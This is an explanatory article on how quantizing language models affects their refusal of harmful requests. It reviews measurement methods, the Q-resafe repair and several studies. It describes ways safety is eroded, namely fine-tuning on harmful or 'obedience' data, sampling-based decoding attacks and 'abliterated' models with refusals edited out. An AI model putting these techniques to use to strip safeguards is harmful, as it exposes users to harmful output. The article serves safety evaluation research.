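# Safety-preserving quantization and mandatory deployment checks for AI models

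## What quantization changes and what a safety-retention test measures

Quantization makes a neural network smaller by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a chat model typically has billions of them. Developers usually publish these weights at 16 bits each, which counts as full precision. People often compress the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight, or fewer, before running it, so that it fits on a cheaper machine and answers faster.

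Quantization changes a model's weights, so it produces a slightly different model. If a developer tests a model at 16 bits and people run it at 4, often nobody has tested the safety of the version they run. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, which a third party can make with a single command. Whoever makes the copy tends to check that it is still capable but assume that it still refuses harmful requests.

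### Rounding the weights

A quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, write the operation as

Q(x) = s × round((x − z)/s) + z

where the scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points and the zero-point z shifts the whole grid. Take four weights, 0.62, −0.31, 0.07 and −1.40, with s = 0.2 and z = 0. Dividing by 0.2 gives 3.1, −1.55, 0.35 and −7. These round to the integers 3, −2, 0 and −7, and multiplying back gives 0.6, −0.4, 0 and −1.4. The file stores only the small integers and the scale. No weight has moved by more than 0.1, half the scale, although the third has disappeared.

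Four bits can represent sixteen integers, such as −8 to 7, so this grid runs from −1.6 to 1.4, and a weight of 1.9 would be stored as 1.4. The scale therefore has to be large enough to cover the largest weight in magnitude. If the last weight were −14.0, the scale would have to be about 2, and the other three weights would all round to zero. Quantizers limit this error by giving each small block of weights its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives 32 weights as the typical block size in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on personal computers.

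Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. At 4 bits each they take 4 GB, plus the scales. If every group of 64 weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, that adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 4.5 GB. Running the model takes more memory because the graphics processor also has to hold a cache for the conversation in progress (Fayyaz, 2026, *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*).

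### Where quantizers spend their precision

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model with no retraining or only light adjustment. Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding in training, so the model learns weights that work well after rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the trainer must use an approximate one. QAT also takes far more data and computing. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that typical post-training methods need a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computing, and their own method compressed a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor. According to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), a developer willing to use QAT can train against a particular file format and release the model in it.

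The simplest form of PTQ, round-to-nearest, treats every weight alike. Better methods account for how rounding changes a layer's output. A layer multiplies its weights W by its inputs X, called activations. The reconstruction error, ‖WX − ŴX‖², measures how far the output moves when the rounded weights Ŵ replace W. The inputs used to compute it come from calibration data, a small sample of text that the quantizer runs through the model. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) from randomly crawled web pages.

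GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. The four weights above show why this helps. If all four inputs equal 1, the exact output is the sum of the weights, −1.02, and round-to-nearest gives −1.2. A simplified version of GPTQ adds each rounding error to the next weight, whereas GPTQ itself spreads the correction over all the remaining weights, according to how the inputs vary together. In the simplified version, the first weight rounds to 0.6 and leaves 0.02, which changes the second weight from −0.31 to −0.29, and that rounds to −0.2. The last two still round to 0 and −1.4, so the output is −1.0. The second weight moves further than it would under round-to-nearest, but the output is much closer to the original.

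It is closer for those inputs, but plain rounding would have done better on an input that reached only the second weight. Which errors count depends on the calibration text, and random web pages presumably contain very few harmful requests followed by refusals. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only accuracy, and called for a thorough study of other effects, especially bias.

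Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observe in *AWQ* that between 0.1 and 1 percent of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that these can be identified by large activations. Their method multiplies these weights by some factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. In the example, doubling 0.07 gives 0.14, which rounds to 0.2. Halving the input then makes the weight count as 0.1, where plain rounding had left 0. Such gains are usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. On OPT-6.7B, an older open model, 3-bit round-to-nearest raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39.

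GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads, and its builds come in a range of sizes. Older types such as Q4_0 give each block of 32 weights a single scale. The types with a K in their names group 256 weights into a super-block with further scales inside it, and many of them mix precisions, giving some parts of the model more bits than the number in the name. Calibration is optional and uses llama.cpp's *imatrix* tool, which computes an importance matrix from any text the user supplies. The sizes in the table below come from the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores come from Kurt's tests of the chat version.

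| Build | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 7.32 | 77.63 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 7.33 | 77.48 | 69.41 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 7.40 | 78.54 | 69.36 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 7.56 | 77.41 | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 8.96 | 68.31 | 65.49 |

The Q4_K_M build takes up less than a third of the original's space, and its mean score is within half a point of the original's. But none of the five benchmarks measures refusal, and Kurt warns that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour either.

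GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats compress only the weights. A 4-bit build of this kind is usually called W4A16, because it has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. It speeds up generation because, as Lin and colleagues show, generation is limited by how fast weights can be moved out of memory. W4A4 also rounds the activations to 4 bits, so the arithmetic itself can run at low precision. This degrades the model much more, because activations change with every prompt and a few very large values force coarser rounding on all the others. When Wee and colleagues applied round-to-nearest at W4A4 to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 7.23 to 118.39. The method with the lowest perplexity in their comparison kept it to 8.29. Both kinds of build are called "4-bit", but a safety finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

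### Counting refusals

After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training teaches it to decline some requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, followed by preference methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which train it toward replies that people prefer.

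The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it answers, so a lower ASR is safer. Qi and colleagues use ASR only for tests in which someone attacks the model, and otherwise call this share the harmfulness rate. The broader definition of ASR is more convenient for studying compression, which can change the rate without an attack. The refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100 percent, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

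A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, therefore needs to be measured separately, and the XSTest benchmark provides 250 safe prompts for this. In Kaya's results, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get around a refusal), while its 4-bit build complied with 34.8 percent. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance rate does not by itself show a gain in safety.

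There are usually too many of these replies for people to label, so the labeling is automated. One method, which takes little computation, is to search for phrases on a keyword list, such as "I cannot". Another is to have a second language model, called a judge model, read each request and reply and assign a label. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares both methods with the labels of two human annotators. An ordinary keyword detector found a third of the refusals, while WildGuard, a judge model, found 95 percent. The keyword detector missed some refusals because one family of models wrote a curly apostrophe where the list had a straight one. The sample deliberately included such failures, and outside them the keyword detector found 60 percent.

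A comparison can tolerate such errors if they stay the same at both precisions, because they can then shrink a real difference but not create one. But compression can change how a model phrases its refusals, and the detector may then catch a different share of them. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests both before and after compression, but the detector catches 90 percent of the refusals before and only 80 percent after. The measured refusal rate would fall from 72 to 64 percent even though the true rate had not changed. In the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues studied, a repaired keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. After correction against the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance had risen by 2.6 points. Judges can also understate harm. On one of Kaya's models, the judge rated 21.1 percent of replies harmful,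 compared with 38.3 percent under human labeling, largely because the replies hit a length limit just as the model began to comply.

### Why a small error might reach refusal first

Fluent text survives 4-bit rounding well. There is a plausible story about why refusal might not.

A model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible token at each step, and the software picks the highest-scoring token or draws from among the high ones. Rounding shifts the scores a little. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that the output doesn't visibly change until the shift exceeds the gap between two candidates, so behaviour that depends on a small gap changes first. For example, if "I" (as in "I cannot") leads "Sure" by 0.3 after a harmful request, and rounding moves the difference by 0.4 in favour of "Sure", the reply opens with "Sure" instead.

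In ordinary prose, a flip of this kind mostly swaps one acceptable word for another. In a refusal, it may determine the rest of the reply, because safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, which had no safety training, and found that their predictions along the text of harmful answers differed far more at the opening than later on. When they forced replies from the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. If safety depends mostly on the opening, losing a refusal's first few tokens would remove most of it. Perplexity would barely change, because it is averaged over every token of a long ordinary text.

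This hypothesis is tentative. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity, which fits poorly with the idea that a single switch controls refusal. Training can also make safety behavior less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged order of training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens as standard DPO did. Finally, quantization can make a model refuse a request that the original only just answered, so the hypothesis predicts that some responses will flip but not whether the total number of refusals will rise or fall.

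Kaya tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would move refusal in the same way. Shuffled and random errors of the same size shifted refusal in small models by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Scaling the real rounding error up and down moved behaviour almost in proportion. In these models, at least, the effect depends on which weights move and in which direction, and the number of bits per weight doesn't measure either.

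### From developer to user

Several parties can handle a model between training and use, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model in the table. Meta, the developer, did the safety training and published the 16-bit weights. Kurt, the quantizer, turned those weights into thirteen compressed files and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a public repository of models. He used one command per build, changing only the name of the rung. Anyone who downloads a build needs a runtime, the software that loads the file and generates replies, in this case llama.cpp. Some people will run the build on their own laptop. Others use models through a host, a company that runs them on its servers, and may never learn what precision the host chose.

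The user of a model can also be its quantizer. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, explains how users can make their own GGUF builds, and llama.cpp's documentation links to a web page that makes them without any setup. The llama.cpp documentation gives perplexity and a related statistic as the usual measures of what a build has lost, so a quantizer who follows it will learn nothing about how quantization affected refusals.

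A safety-retention test compares the safety behaviour of a quantized build with that of its full-precision original, against a stated limit on the permitted loss. It would run right after quantization, before a repository publishes the build or a host serves it. The tester gives both versions the same harmful and harmless prompts, keeps the prompt format, sampling settings and maximum reply length constant, labels both sets of replies in the same way, and counts the pairs whose labels differ. The test uses the file that people will run, in a named runtime. If a host later rounds the activations as well, the result no longer applies to the version its users get.

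Kaya ran 8-bit builds as a control because they predict text almost exactly as the originals do. The judge's label still changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, while the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points. A single reply that flips from refusal to compliance therefore proves little. The relevant measure is the net shift in the overall rates, and Kaya accepts a build as equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval of that shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

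Suppose the test has 500 harmful prompts, of which the original refuses 450 and the build 440. The build answers 25 prompts that the original refused and refuses 15 that the original answered. The refusal rate changes by −2 points, with an interval of roughly −4.1 to +0.1, and the build passes. With only 100 prompts and the same proportions, the interval is −6.6 to +2.6, and the build fails because the test is too small to rule out a larger loss. A rule that required only "no significant difference" would pass the build in both cases, and would favour whoever ran the smallest test.

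One researcher chose the 5-point limit for an experiment, and nobody has shown that a 4-point loss is harmless. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 83.3 percent of the English prompts in one benchmark at full precision, 80.6 percent after AWQ and 78.7 percent after GPTQ. Gemma-7B became very slightly safer under both methods. On these averages, all four quantized builds would pass a 5-point limit, but a 3-point limit would stop the GPTQ build of Llama. The standard deviations for Llama also exceed 3 points, so the averages alone should not decide whether a build passes.

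The test is relative, too. An original that answers half of all harmful requests can hand down the habit, and its builds will pass.

### Requiring a test, or requiring a method

Either of two rules might address concerns about untested builds. The first would require whoever releases a build to test it and show that it stays within the limit, however they compressed it. The second would require safety-preserving quantization, meaning compression whose objective or procedure includes keeping safety behaviour. For example, Wee and colleagues' method adjusts the model before rounding so that its predictions stay close to those of the safety-trained original and away from those of the base model from before safety training.

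These proposals need different evidence. The case for a testing rule depends on whether compression shifts safety by amounts that existing checks miss, and on whether an affordable test can catch the shift. A rule about methods needs stronger evidence, because it is justified only if some method keeps refusals intact across models, bit widths and runtimes, including untested combinations. The same build can also pass one rule and fail the other. An ordinary GPTQ build that kept its refusals would satisfy the testing rule but break the rule about methods. If an approved method failed on an unusual model, the build would satisfy the rule about methods but fail the testing rule, and its users would be worse off because the model would no longer refuse harmful requests.

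## Q-resafe: measuring and repairing safety in two chat models

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that four compression methods made two open chat models answer far more harmful requests, with much smaller losses in general quality, and they proposed a repair. Under the same test conditions, AWQ at 4 bits raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat by about 17 points, from 25.1 to 42.4 percent. Their most striking comparison, a rise from 0.3 to 42.4 percent, uses a figure for the uncompressed model from different test conditions.

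### Four methods, two models

Chen and colleagues compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits using four methods. AWQ rounds the finished model's weights without further training. AQLM replaces small groups of weights with sums of entries from learned tables, then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT retrains all the weights while simulating the rounding. QLoRA rounds the weights, freezes them, and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

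AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all need training data, and Chen and colleagues tried three kinds. The benign data are ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection. The harmful data pair harmful instructions with answers that comply. The obedience data contain nothing toxic, but ten examples teach the model that it is an "absolutely obedient agent". Chen and colleagues discuss all three as calibration data, although the model is trained on them. AWQ also runs sample text through the model, but only to find the weights with large activations. Chen and colleagues did not test whether harmful text would do damage when used only for that purpose.

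The safety measure is ASR on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval measure general quality. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is how often the tested model wins. The table gives the main results at 4 bits, using benign data for the methods that involve training.

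| Version | Llama ASR (%) | Llama MT-Bench | Llama AlpacaEval | Gemma ASR (%) | Gemma MT-Bench | Gemma AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 6.65 | 71.37 | 9.2 | 6.25 | 66.53 |
| AWQ | 42.4 | 6.51 | 68.37 | 17.9 | 6.14 | 65.40 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 6.40 | 66.42 | 25.3 | 6.12 | 61.75 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 6.71 | 66.54 | 20.7 | 6.28 | 62.85 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 6.40 | 63.92 | 39.4 | 6.15 | 59.13 |

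On these figures, a developer who checked only MT-Bench would see almost no change, even though the builds answered many more harmful requests. Using 8 bits instead of 4 hardly helped, since each 8-bit build's ASR was at most 3.3 points below that of its 4-bit counterpart. Harmful data raised ASR much more, with the 4-bit Llama builds answering between 71.2 and 85.3 percent of harmful requests after ten harmful examples. Obedience data had a similar effect.

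Chen and colleagues conclude that all four methods compromise safety, and that quantization-aware training generally preserves more of it than post-training quantization if the data are benign. That ranking is weakly supported, because QLoRA, which they count as quantization-aware training, did as badly as AWQ, and they tested AWQ differently from everything else in the table.

### The original under the same sampling

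Because AWQ involves no training data that they could vary, Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings instead, which is known as a decoding attack. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities reach p. Changing any of these can make a model, compressed or not, open with something other than its usual refusal, so the attack also has to be run on the original model. Chen and colleagues did this, but they report the results only in a later table, alongside the repair.

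| Sampling setting | Original ASR (%) | AWQ 8-bit | AWQ 4-bit | Rise at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 37.1 | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 38.2 | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 17.3 |

The headline compares the 4-bit build at its worst setting with the original model when it was not under this kind of attack. The average rise across the six settings is 11.8 points. That would still be a serious loss, more than twice Kaya's 5-point limit, but it is a little over a quarter of the 42 points that the headline implies. On Gemma, the gap at top-p 0.7 is 7.5 points.

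The text also conflicts with the table. It gives the 42.4 percent figure for a temperature of 0.95, where the table has 37.1. Elsewhere it gives AWQ's damage to Llama as up to 7.3 points, which is the rise at that temperature alone. A second classifier gave 41.5 percent for the 4-bit build, so the labels seem sound, but that check again uses 0.3 percent for the original.

A separate ablation gives 17.4 percent for the same model and method at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues do not state which sampling settings they used for AWQ there. If they used the defaults, the rise from 0.3 percent is again about 17 points. The agreement may be a coincidence rather than confirmation.

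The 8-bit results are another reason for caution. An 8-bit grid is about 17 times as fine as a 4-bit grid over the same range, so it should do far less damage. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit builds barely changed the overall rates. Here the 8-bit AWQ build shows an average rise of 10.0 points, 85 percent of the rise at 4 bits, which is hard to explain by rounding alone. A difference in software or prompt format between the tests of the original model and those of the builds would explain it better, though nothing in the paper settles the matter.

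Reporting each build's results next to those of its own original avoids much of this trouble. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) does this for a different kind of compression, which rounds the stored conversation rather than the weights. Mistral-7B refused 61.9 percent of AdvBench requests with a 4-bit cache and 63.1 percent without compression, a drop of 1.2 points. Comparing the compressed Mistral with an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 93.1 percent, would make the effect of compression look much larger.

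### How much of the damage comes from training

Harmful training data can undo a model's safety training even without quantization. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3 percent of test prompts before training on ten harmful examples and 50.0 percent afterward. To isolate the effect of quantization, a tester has to compare the quantized model with a full-precision model trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues give such controls for harmful data in an appendix. The ASR figures below are percentages, and all builds are 4-bit.

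| Model and number of harmful examples | Full precision | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama, 100 | 80.3 | 81.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Gemma, 10 | 42.3 | 55.4 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Gemma, 100 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 75.9 | 70.9 |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Gemma's ASR by 33 points at full precision and by 44 to 52 points in the quantized builds. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounts for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the increase in those builds. With 100 examples, it accounts for at least nine tenths, and the AQLM build was slightly safer than the full-precision control.

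The Llama controls are less trustworthy. All six, three for harmful data and three for obedience data, match the figures in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* to the decimal, except that the values for 50 and 100 harmful examples are swapped. But the earlier team took its harmful examples from another source, tested on 330 prompts of its own and counted only the replies that GPT-4 gave the highest harm score. A new experiment on AdvBench would be unlikely to reproduce all six numbers. Chen and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper, in which case the Llama rows compare results from two different experiments. Gemma did not yet exist when that paper came out, so the Gemma controls must come from somewhere else.

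The appendix gives no control result for benign data, but the 2023 paper again suggests what it might have been. After one pass of fine-tuning on each of three harmless datasets, full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat answered between 12.1 and 18.8 percent of harmful requests. AQLM's 18.5 percent and LLM-QAT's 16.9 percent fall within that range, so training alone could have caused nearly all of their damage, but QLoRA's 42.3 percent is far above it. It is also unclear how much benign data the builds saw, because Chen and colleagues describe ten UltraChat samples in one place and a full pass over a 200,000-conversation version in another.

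Their bit-width ablation is more informative here because it varies the precision while keeping the benign training data the same. It covers only Llama. The table gives the ASR in percent, and its last column shows the repaired builds.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
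| 3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

For the three methods that involve training, going from 8 to 4 bits raises ASR by less than 2 points, while going from 4 to 2 bits raises it by 20 to 40. The high ASR of their 4-bit builds must therefore come mostly from something the 8-bit builds share, and training is the obvious candidate. Below 4 bits, the loss of precision itself also seems to reduce safety.

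Later papers disagree about whether quantized models lose more safety than full-precision ones during fine-tuning. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, fine-tuned full-precision and GPTQ versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same mixture of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 ordinary ones. The ASR afterwards was 89.4 percent for the full-precision model and 83.7 percent for the GPTQ model, though these are initial results from a short paper. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, claims instead that quantized models lose substantially more safety, and attributes this to an initial shift from rounding followed by a distorted course of training. Both findings may hold if the gap depends on the amount of harmful data. In Chen and colleagues' Gemma results, the gap was clear at ten harmful examples but had largely closed at 100, when even the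 full-precision model had lost most of its safety.

### How the repair works

Q-resafe is a patch for a build that already exists. It trains the build to prefer the original model's answers to its own.

For each prompt x, the original model writes an answer y⁺ and the quantized build writes an answer y⁻. Training treats y⁺ as preferred and y⁻ as dispreferred. No person or judge model checks which answer is safer, so if the original complies with a harmful request and the build refuses, training on the pair teaches the build to comply.

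Training then minimizes the DPO loss:

L = −average of log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here p(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x in the build under repair, and p₀(y|x) is the same probability in the unrepaired build. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much a change in probability counts. The average is over all the pairs.

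At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 20 and lowers the other answer's by 30, the expression inside σ becomes 0.01 × (20 + 30) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. These are small changes per token in an answer of several hundred tokens. Dividing by p₀ makes the loss depend on how far the build has moved from its starting point, which discourages it from drifting far during the repair.

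Chen and colleagues want to change only the weights that matter for safety and leave the rest of the build as it was. To find them they use the SNIP score, which other researchers devised for deciding which weights to delete from a network. The score of a weight w is

I(w) = | w × ∂ℓ/∂w |

where ℓ = −log p(y|x) is the model's error in predicting answer y, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.03, so it counts as more important despite being smaller. The method averages each weight's score over the calibration data and calls the highest-scoring share "safety-critical". Nothing in the formula refers to safety, however. If the calibration data are ordinary conversations, the score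 finds the weights that matter for ordinary conversation.

The selected weights form a mask M, a grid with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. The method recomputes the mask every 1,000 steps, because the ranking shifts as the build changes. The patched weights are

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

where Q₀ holds the build's existing weights, A and B are two narrower matrices that the training adjusts, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Quant rounds the update to the same low-precision format as the build. Without that step the result would no longer be a 4-bit model.

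Unlike this equation, the printed algorithm masks A and B separately and then rounds their whole product, leaving out M. Each entry of A affects an entire row of AB, so masking the two matrices separately does not confine the update to the chosen weights. The share of weights that change may therefore be larger than the nominal share.

### What the repair achieved

The patch cut the 4-bit Llama build's ASR from 42.2 to 1.8 percent with benign data and 60 percent of the weights selected. This took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Selecting 20 percent took half an hour but left the ASR at 13.9 percent. The patch also worked on formats from bitsandbytes, a popular compression library, though less completely. In FP4, one of the library's 4-bit formats, the ASR fell from 35.2 to 6.0 percent.

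The improvement in safety does not appear to come from selecting which weights to update, although Chen and colleagues credit it to that selection. Updating every weight gave the lowest ASR in their comparison, 1.6 percent, and the 42.2 percent they cite for "no identification" is for the build with no weights updated. On a QLoRA build, ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both reached 2.4 percent, but DPO took 3.8 hours, so the benefit of selection is that it saves computing time. Selection does not seem to protect quality either, since MT-Bench scores rose steadily from 6.4 to 7.3 as the share of weights updated increased.

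That last number is also odd because the original model scored only 6.65, and a patch that merely restored the original's behaviour shouldn't surpass it. The appendix mentions training pairs written with the help of two GPT-based systems, which may explain the gain. If so, some of the safety improvement could come from new training rather than from recovering what compression had damaged.

Q-resafe looks even stronger when the data is harmful. After 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit Llama model with Q-resafe answered 14.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 81.9 to 95.7 percent for the other methods. But as the algorithm is written, Q-resafe takes only the prompts from the dataset and uses the original model to generate the preferred answers, most of which would be refusals, while the other methods learned from the harmful answers themselves. The examples and the 520 test prompts also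 both came from AdvBench, so up to 100 of the test prompts could have appeared in the repair data unless Chen and colleagues removed them.

None of these tests measured over-refusal. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that had begun to refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

A second version of Q-resafe involves no training. It scores the weights of the original model, keeps the highest-scoring ones at 16 bits and rounds the others. Chen and colleagues advertise restored safety "without retraining or sacrificing efficiency" on their project page, but only this version avoids retraining. The resulting 4-bit Llama build stayed within 1.3 points of the original under all six sampling settings.

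The build's size depends on how many weights stay at 16 bits, which Chen and colleagues do not state for this experiment. At the 60 percent they use by default elsewhere, the build would average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than an ordinary 8-bit build, so it would not be surprising if it behaved like the original. Keeping 5 percent would lower the average to 4.6 bits, but no result shows whether 5 percent is enough. The same version at 8 bits scored up to 4.4 points safer than the original, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be noise.

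### Using the patch today

Both models are old and fairly small. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and has about 7 billion weights, while Gemma-7B dates from early 2024 and, despite its name, has about 8.5 billion. Results on them are weak evidence about models that have different safety training or are many times larger.

The training version also needs more memory than its description suggests. A and B save memory when they are narrow, and the main text gives their width, called the rank, as 2,048. At that rank, A and B together contain as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size of many of Llama-2-7B's weight matrices, so there is no saving. The appendix gives the rank as 128, which would cut that count to a sixteenth. Someone trying to reproduce the 1.2-hour figure would need to know which rank is correct.

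Applying the patch also requires the original model and enough memory to run it. That is easy for a developer or someone who just made the build, but harder for someone who downloaded a 4-bit file because the original was too big for their machine. Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model, such as GPT or Claude, when the original is unavailable. The patch would then train the build to behave like a different model, and a safety-retention test against the original would no longer measure whether the repair had worked.

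No independent team seems to have rerun the assessment or the repair. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, a later version of their paper on alignment-aware quantization, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that Q-resafe needs extra curated data and loses efficiency by mixing precisions. They build safety into the compression objective instead, but did not compare their method with Q-resafe. Other groups have proposed repairs that need less computation. *Q-realign* (2026) describes restoring safety in a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model during quantization, in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* protects selected weights without retraining.

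## A study of 66 quantized models, and why findings differ

Chen and colleagues tested two models, both now old. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models, made with four PTQ and two QAT methods, on four benchmarks. In its tests, no method was safest across all models, precisions and benchmarks. Both PTQ and QAT could weaken safety, and the QAT methods, which included QLoRA, tended to do worse. Chen and colleagues had ranked QAT above PTQ, although QLoRA did badly in their tests too.

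Other teams have found hardly any loss of safety, and some have found that compressed models are harder to attack. Differences in models, prompts and scoring explain much of the disagreement.

### Results by method and bit width

Easy test questions cannot distinguish a slightly damaged model from an intact one. To get harder questions, Kharinaev and colleagues started with XSafety, an existing collection. They had GPT-4o rate each question ten times, from 0 to 100, on how likely a model was to decline it on ethical grounds. They dropped every question that averaged below 50 and reviewed the rest by hand. This left the 1,067 English questions that make up OpenSafetyMini.

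Five linguists then labelled 4,268 answers, one to each question from each of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version was "abliterated", meaning its weights had been edited to remove refusals. A judge model (Gemma 2 27B) labelled the answers from the other builds, and its labels matched the linguists' 92 percent of the time. The harder questions showed a larger gap between the abliterated version and the original. The abliterated version's share of safe answers was 10 percentage points lower on XSafety and 30 points lower on OpenSafetyMini.

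The first version of the paper gives detailed results for ten builds of two models. The table shows the share of OpenSafetyMini answers that the judge rated safe and the change from the original model in percentage points. QUIP#, like AQLM, replaces groups of weights with entries from a lookup table. QUIK, like AWQ, rounds weights one by one, but it leaves the most important ones unrounded.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B safe (%) | Change | Mistral-7B safe (%) | Change |
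|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | – | 84.8 | – |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | −3.6 | 83.1 | −1.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | +0.2 | 76.4 | −8.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | −8.6 | 79.5 | −5.3 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | −8.8 | 70.1 | −14.7 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | −4.0 | 77.9 | −6.9 |

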